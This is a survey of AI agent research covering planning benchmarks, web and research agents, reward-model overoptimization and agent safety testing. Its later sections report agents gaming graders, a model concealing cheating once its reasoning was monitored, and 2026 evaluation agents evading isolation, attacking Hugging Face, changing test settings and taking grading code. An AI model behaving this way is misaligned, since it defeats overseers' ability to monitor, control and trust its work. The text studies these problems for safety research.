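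In the original experiments, feedback about the cause of each error raised the share of plans that the simulator could execute from 78% to 99%. The share that were also correct, according to four human judges, rose only from 36% to 42%. Trying the model's other suggestions without explaining the errors made 97% of plans executable but only 29% correct.

Telling the model why a step had failed seemed to help, since 42% of its plans were then correct, compared with 30% when it was told only that the step had failed. In the larger evaluation that Raman and colleagues ran later, this advantage almost disappeared, with 43% of plans correct when the model was told the cause and 41% when it wasn't.

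*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), a poster at the 2023 workshop, relies more heavily on feedback. A language model writes its plan as a Python program, with a test after each subgoal. If the task is to put clean lettuce on the dining table, one test checks that the agent is holding the lettuce. When a test fails, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding and what just happened. The model then revises the plan, and the agent resumes from the point of failure.

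Sun and colleagues tested AdaPlanner on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the text game that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. With the same GPT-3 model, AdaPlanner succeeded 92% of the time and ReAct 62%. Reflexion, which writes notes about its failures and starts the task again, reached 88% with a combination of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When AdaPlanner wrote its plans in ordinary language instead of code, the success rate of its GPT-3.5 version fell from 81% to 46%.

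These gains don't contradict the negative results, because the feedback came from outside the model. VirtualHome and ALFWorld report whether an action worked and reject impossible ones. They serve much the same purpose as the sound checker that raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score to 88%.

The household tasks also differ from Blocksworld because feedback can give the agent new facts. A Blocksworld problem gives all the relevant facts at the start, so the checker can only point out mistakes. In ALFWorld, the lettuce may be in any of more than 50 places. No planner could know which in advance, but an agent that looks around learns something new with each step. A high score in ALFWorld shows that an agent can adapt, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent plans when it has to rely on its own reasoning.

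### Self-checking with a better prompt

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from October 2024 and overturned the negative result on self-checking. Its prompt asks the model to go through its plan one action at a time, check the preconditions and write out the resulting state, as a checking program does. The 2023 prompt had given GPT-4 the rules and the plan but no procedure for checking the plan.

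With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini checked each plan five times and took a majority vote, it did almost as well as with a sound checker. On a hard set of delivery problems, however, self-checking raised the score only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller model Gemma 2 did not improve on Blocksworld.

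Both the models and the prompts had changed since 2023, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Still, the 2023 results evidently applied to GPT-4 with a particular kind of prompt, not to language models in general.

### Planning scores in 2025 and 2026

Results changed further with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several of these models on 360 new problems from eight domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the test set that grew out of the 2022 paper. The models could not use tools, and a sound validator checked every plan.

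For comparison, the team ran classical planners, programs that search systematically for a valid plan. The table gives results for the best one, Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition. For the last column, the team replaced all the names of objects and actions with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
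|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Using random names tests whether a model relies on familiar words. GPT-4.1 clearly did, since *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model's score on easier problems fell from 92% to 18% when the names changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and only 14 fewer with random ones.

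In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite the random names. It may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But it lost as many solutions across those four domains as across the four it never identified, seven in each group, so recognizing the domains can't be the main reason for its success.

Other recent results are consistent with this. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench test sets without help, and the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a difficult Blocksworld set, while two classical planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes.

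The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. Classical planners still have some advantages, and one of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 31 problems about planetary rovers while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16. Classical planners also run on a single processor core, often finishing in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. Some classical planners can guarantee the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not ask the models to do. The argument for using outside checkers has held up better than the claim that models can't plan, since even the best model failed on almost a third of the problems.

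### WebArena

WebArena, by Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, tests agents on tasks on websites, where much of the work people want from agents takes place. The organizers of the 2023 workshop also accepted several other papers on web agents, including *The Unsolved Challenges of LLMs in Open-Ended Web Tasks*.

WebArena supplies working copies of websites that researchers run on their own machines. Live websites change constantly, which makes results hard to reproduce, and an agent's mistakes there can have real consequences. The copies include a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site, along with a map and reference works. The 812 tasks are instructions, such as to find out how much a customer spent in a certain month or to post a question in a suitable forum.

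WebArena scores agents on the outcome of a task, not the steps they take, so an agent can succeed in a way the designers didn't foresee. If the task is to answer a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. If the task is to change something on a site, a program checks the site afterwards, for example to see whether a requested post exists.

In the original experiments, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2% of a sample of them. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator, its web-browsing agent, completed 58.1%.

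Outcome grading depends on comparing an agent's answer accurately with the reference answer. In a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena had accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey when the correct answer was 63 minutes. Such errors matter more as scores rise, because small differences between strong agents may come from the grader.

### Agents that run experiments

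*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, by Qian Huang, Jian Vora, Percy Liang and Jure Leskovec, tested whether agents could do some of the work of a machine learning researcher. An agent receives a dataset, a description of the problem and a simple working program. It can read and edit files, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. An attempt succeeds if the final model performs at least 10% better than the starting program.

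The GPT-4 agent succeeded almost 90% of the time on some older, well-known datasets, but only about 10% of the time on recent Kaggle competitions, which are public data analysis contests. It never succeeded on BabyLM, a research challenge to train language models on little text. The older problems may have been easier, and GPT-4 had probably seen many published solutions to them during training. The average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how such an agent would handle a new research question.

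Later benchmarks compared agents more directly with people. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) used 75 Kaggle competitions, and its best agent reached bronze-medal level or better in 16.9% of them. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published the same year, gave agents and human experts the same open-ended research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The 2023 benchmark had not measured this effect of time.

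## What the papers showed about rewards and the risks of agents

Most benchmarks at the workshops measured whether an agent could complete a task. A smaller group of papers examined whether a high-scoring agent had done what people wanted, and what harm it might cause. Neither call for papers listed safety or alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), but both allowed unlisted topics.

Judging by their titles, two of the 54 papers in 2022 were mainly about safety: one on eliciting the wishes of many people, and *Revealing the Bias in Large Language Models via Reward Structured Questions*. In 2023, at least five of the 100 papers were. Two dealt with overoptimization, one with social dilemmas among agents, one with an emulated environment for finding agents' risks, and one, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, with training language models on relative preferences. The share was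 about one in twenty in both years, while the number of papers on language-model agents and planners quadrupled. The count leaves out several papers on designing rewards, which also bear on safety.

### Many people and many agents

A system that acts for a whole population can't ask every person every question. In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the missing answers. If *N* people have views on *K* questions and researchers collect *n* answers, the data efficiency is *NK*/*n*. With 1,000 people, 1,000 questions and 10,000 answers, it is 100, meaning there are 100 possible answers for each one collected.

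Konya and colleagues' model, STUMP, combines a language model with a latent factor model, a statistical method that infers a person's likely views from patterns in other people's answers. They reported ways of choosing questions for which efficiency grows in proportion to *n*, so twice as many answers would cover four times as many combinations of person and question. The results are predictions, and are probably least reliable for people with unusual combinations of views.

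In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) studied agents in social dilemmas, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Suppose that each of two agents gains 2 by polluting a shared river and makes the other lose 3. Each does better by polluting, whatever the other does, yet if both pollute, each ends up with −1. A binding contract that makes a polluter give the other agent 3 would remove the incentive to pollute.

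The team built social dilemmas in Minecraft for agents that, like Voyager, choose their actions by prompting a language model. Their preliminary experiments suggested that contracts improved the outcome. In its summary of the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) cited the flash crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading programs interacted to cause a record fall in the Dow Jones index within a single day. Contracts are only a partial remedy, because no contract can distinguish every situation that might matter later.

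### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. The model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and training adjusts the scores so that they predict people's choices:

*P*(*y*₂ preferred to *y*₁) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

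When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, its answers usually improve at first. But the reward model learned from a fixed set of answers, and it makes more mistakes as the new answers become less like them. Training also favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Eventually the answers get worse even as their scores keep rising, which is called overoptimization.

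A common protection is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty limits the damage, but it also limits real improvements.

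### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models instead of one. If they make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the others. The team tested three ways to combine the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ:

- the mean, (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₖ)/*k*
- the minimum, min(*R*₁, …, *R*ₖ)
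- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

Suppose that three reward models score two answers, and that λ is 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 1.99 |
| B | 4.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The mean picks B because of a single enthusiastic score. The other two methods pick A, on which the models agree.

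Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, so Coste and colleagues used an earlier design in which a large reward model stands in for people. This "gold" model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled the preference data, and the team trained much smaller reward models on its labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed only in the random seed of their final training.

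The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, where the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean showed some when labels were wrong, as the example suggests.

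Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum of the reward models' scores, or penalizing their variance, reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty, so the penalty seems to work by limiting disagreement, as intended.

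### When all the reward models are wrong

The example could also include an answer C, with scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. If C is long and empty and all three models score long answers too highly, every method in the table will choose it. The variance penalty is almost zero because the three scores are so close.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem using real human preferences two months after the ensemble paper appeared. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

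On a summarization task using best-of-*n* sampling, an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining picked summaries that beat the original model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, like that of Coste and colleagues, and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. All three figures may be too high, because the automatic judge that compared the summaries was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

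Even the more diverse ensembles had faults in common. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality. After training for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Their conclusion is the more reliable one because their data came from people and their reward models were more varied.

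Researchers have since mostly tried to make ensembles more efficient or more diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that share most of one network, average the parameters of several reward models, or route each answer to specialized parts of a model. None of these designs helps much when all the parts share the same error.

### Stopping at the right score

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead stopped increasing a score once it was no longer useful. Developers often add up the scores from several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality, and must decide how much weight to give each. Moskovitz and colleagues found that each reward model has a threshold beyond which a higher score goes with worse ratings, and that correlations between the models affect where the thresholds lie.

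Their method treats the thresholds as constraints. In the form that *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested, training keeps the model close to its starting point while bringing the reward to its target. With several reward models, the quantity to maximize is

*r*₀ + μ₁(*r*₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(*r*₂ − θ₂) + …

where *r*₀ rewards closeness to the starting model, *r*ᵢ is the score from reward model *i*, and θᵢ is its threshold. The weights μᵢ, known as Lagrange multipliers, change during training. If a score is below its threshold, its weight rises. If it goes above, the weight falls, so there is less reason to push further.

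This sets the weights automatically, but someone still has to find the thresholds. The 2025 paper did so by training without a KL penalty and comparing the scores with a gold model's. Moskovitz and colleagues also offered a way to search for the thresholds during a single training run. Both methods need a better measure of quality than the reward models themselves, at least for occasional checks, and developers may not have one for tasks that people find hard to judge.

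### Letting other models supply the reward

Outside language tasks, people often write reward functions by hand, which is difficult. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Several papers at the 2023 workshop used pretrained models to do part of this work.

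In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) needed only a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to define the reward. They used CLIP, a model that turns text and images into vectors and gives matching text and images similar vectors. The reward at each moment was the cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and the vector for an image of the simulated robot.

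The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, including kneeling and the splits. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary standing, so CLIP probably gave both nearly the same reward. The robot's round feet may have made it impossible to balance on one leg. One of the researchers judged all the attempts.

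The robot learned to kneel in only 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours and camera angle, compared with 100% after the team made the picture more realistic and moved the camera. Three smaller versions of CLIP failed completely. This kind of reward measures whether a scene looks right, so an agent could earn it without doing the task. Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to fix many of the failures they saw, but still called for independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

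In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to help train a separate agent to play NetHack, a difficult game of exploring dungeons and fighting monsters. The game displays short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the more promising one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the agent with reinforcement learning. The agent scored higher than one trained directly on the game score, probably because it was rewarded for useful steps long before they earned points.

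In another task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the reward for completing the task, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they saw it almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made that monster look like the oracle. The game's test checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it recorded a success.

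An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. The agent trained with both rewards had learned to survive and explore from Motif's reward, and those skills let it reach a loophole in the task reward. The team called this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. A slightly reworded prompt for Llama 2 led to an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. This difference would be hard to predict from reading the two prompts.

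In *Eureka*, GPT-4 wrote the reward function as code. It received a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then wrote 16 candidates. The system trained an agent with each candidate, measured the agents' success, and gave GPT-4 the best candidate with a summary of how training had gone. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more. Each task had five separate searches of five rounds, for a total of 400 candidates.

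The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. People still supplied the measure of success used to pick the best candidate. If that measure has a loophole like the one in NetHack, a search through 400 reward functions is more likely to find it than a person who tries a handful.

### Exploiting the grader in 2025 and 2026

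Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes tests. This avoids some faults of reward models, such as favoring long answers or lists. But a model can still learn to pass the program's checks without doing the work.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned during training to make coding tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The team could often detect the cheating by reading the model's written reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

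METR, which developed RE-Bench, found similar behaviour in finished models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the grading in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but its code found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated and returned that.

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

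In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI described a related episode on 19 July. Five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

These agents acted to learn about the grading and, in the second episode, to change the conditions of the test. This went well beyond overoptimization in the 2023 papers, where a model only changes its answers to suit a fixed reward model. Training that rewards high scores is a plausible cause, but the incidents alone can't establish it. Ensembles and thresholds would not have addressed the isolation failure that let the agents communicate and act outside the test.

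### Testing agents with imaginary tools

At the 2023 workshop, Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong and colleagues presented *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which describes a way to test agents for dangerous behaviour without their actions having real effects. One language model simulates the tools that the agent uses, and another grades the safety of the agent's actions.

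Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent would send money to the wrong person. The agent receives an instruction and a description of a banking tool. When it orders a payment, the language model that simulates the tool, rather than a bank, writes a plausible reply, such as a confirmation or an error message, and the agent continues from there. The grader then reads the whole record for risky actions, such as paying without checking an ambiguous name.

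With an emulator, a tester can try a new tool by describing it, without the working copies of websites that WebArena needs. The tester can also set up rare and dangerous situations that would be hard to arrange with real software. Both advantages make the method well suited to a broad search for problems.

However, the results depend on two more language models, one that emulates the tools and one that grades the agent. The emulator may produce a reply that no real bank would give, and a failure that follows from it is weak evidence about the agent. The grader may miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one. People therefore need to check a sample of the records for unrealistic replies and grading errors. Emulating the tools also does not isolate the computer running the agent, so a highly capable agent would still need separate containment.

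### When models suspect a test

A newer difficulty with simulated tests of every kind is that a model may behave better when it takes a situation for a test than it would in real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), the model also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

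A careful model might reasonably consider that it is being tested, and it can do so without acting on the idea. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing cases where the model mentions a test with cases where it doesn't. But at 96%, few cases without a mention are left, and they may be unusual in other ways. Recognizing a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored.

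Emulated tools may make the problem worse, because invented names, files and replies can contain small inconsistencies that a capable model detects. Testers can make the environment more convincing with real software and data, but then they need much stronger barriers between the agent and the outside world.
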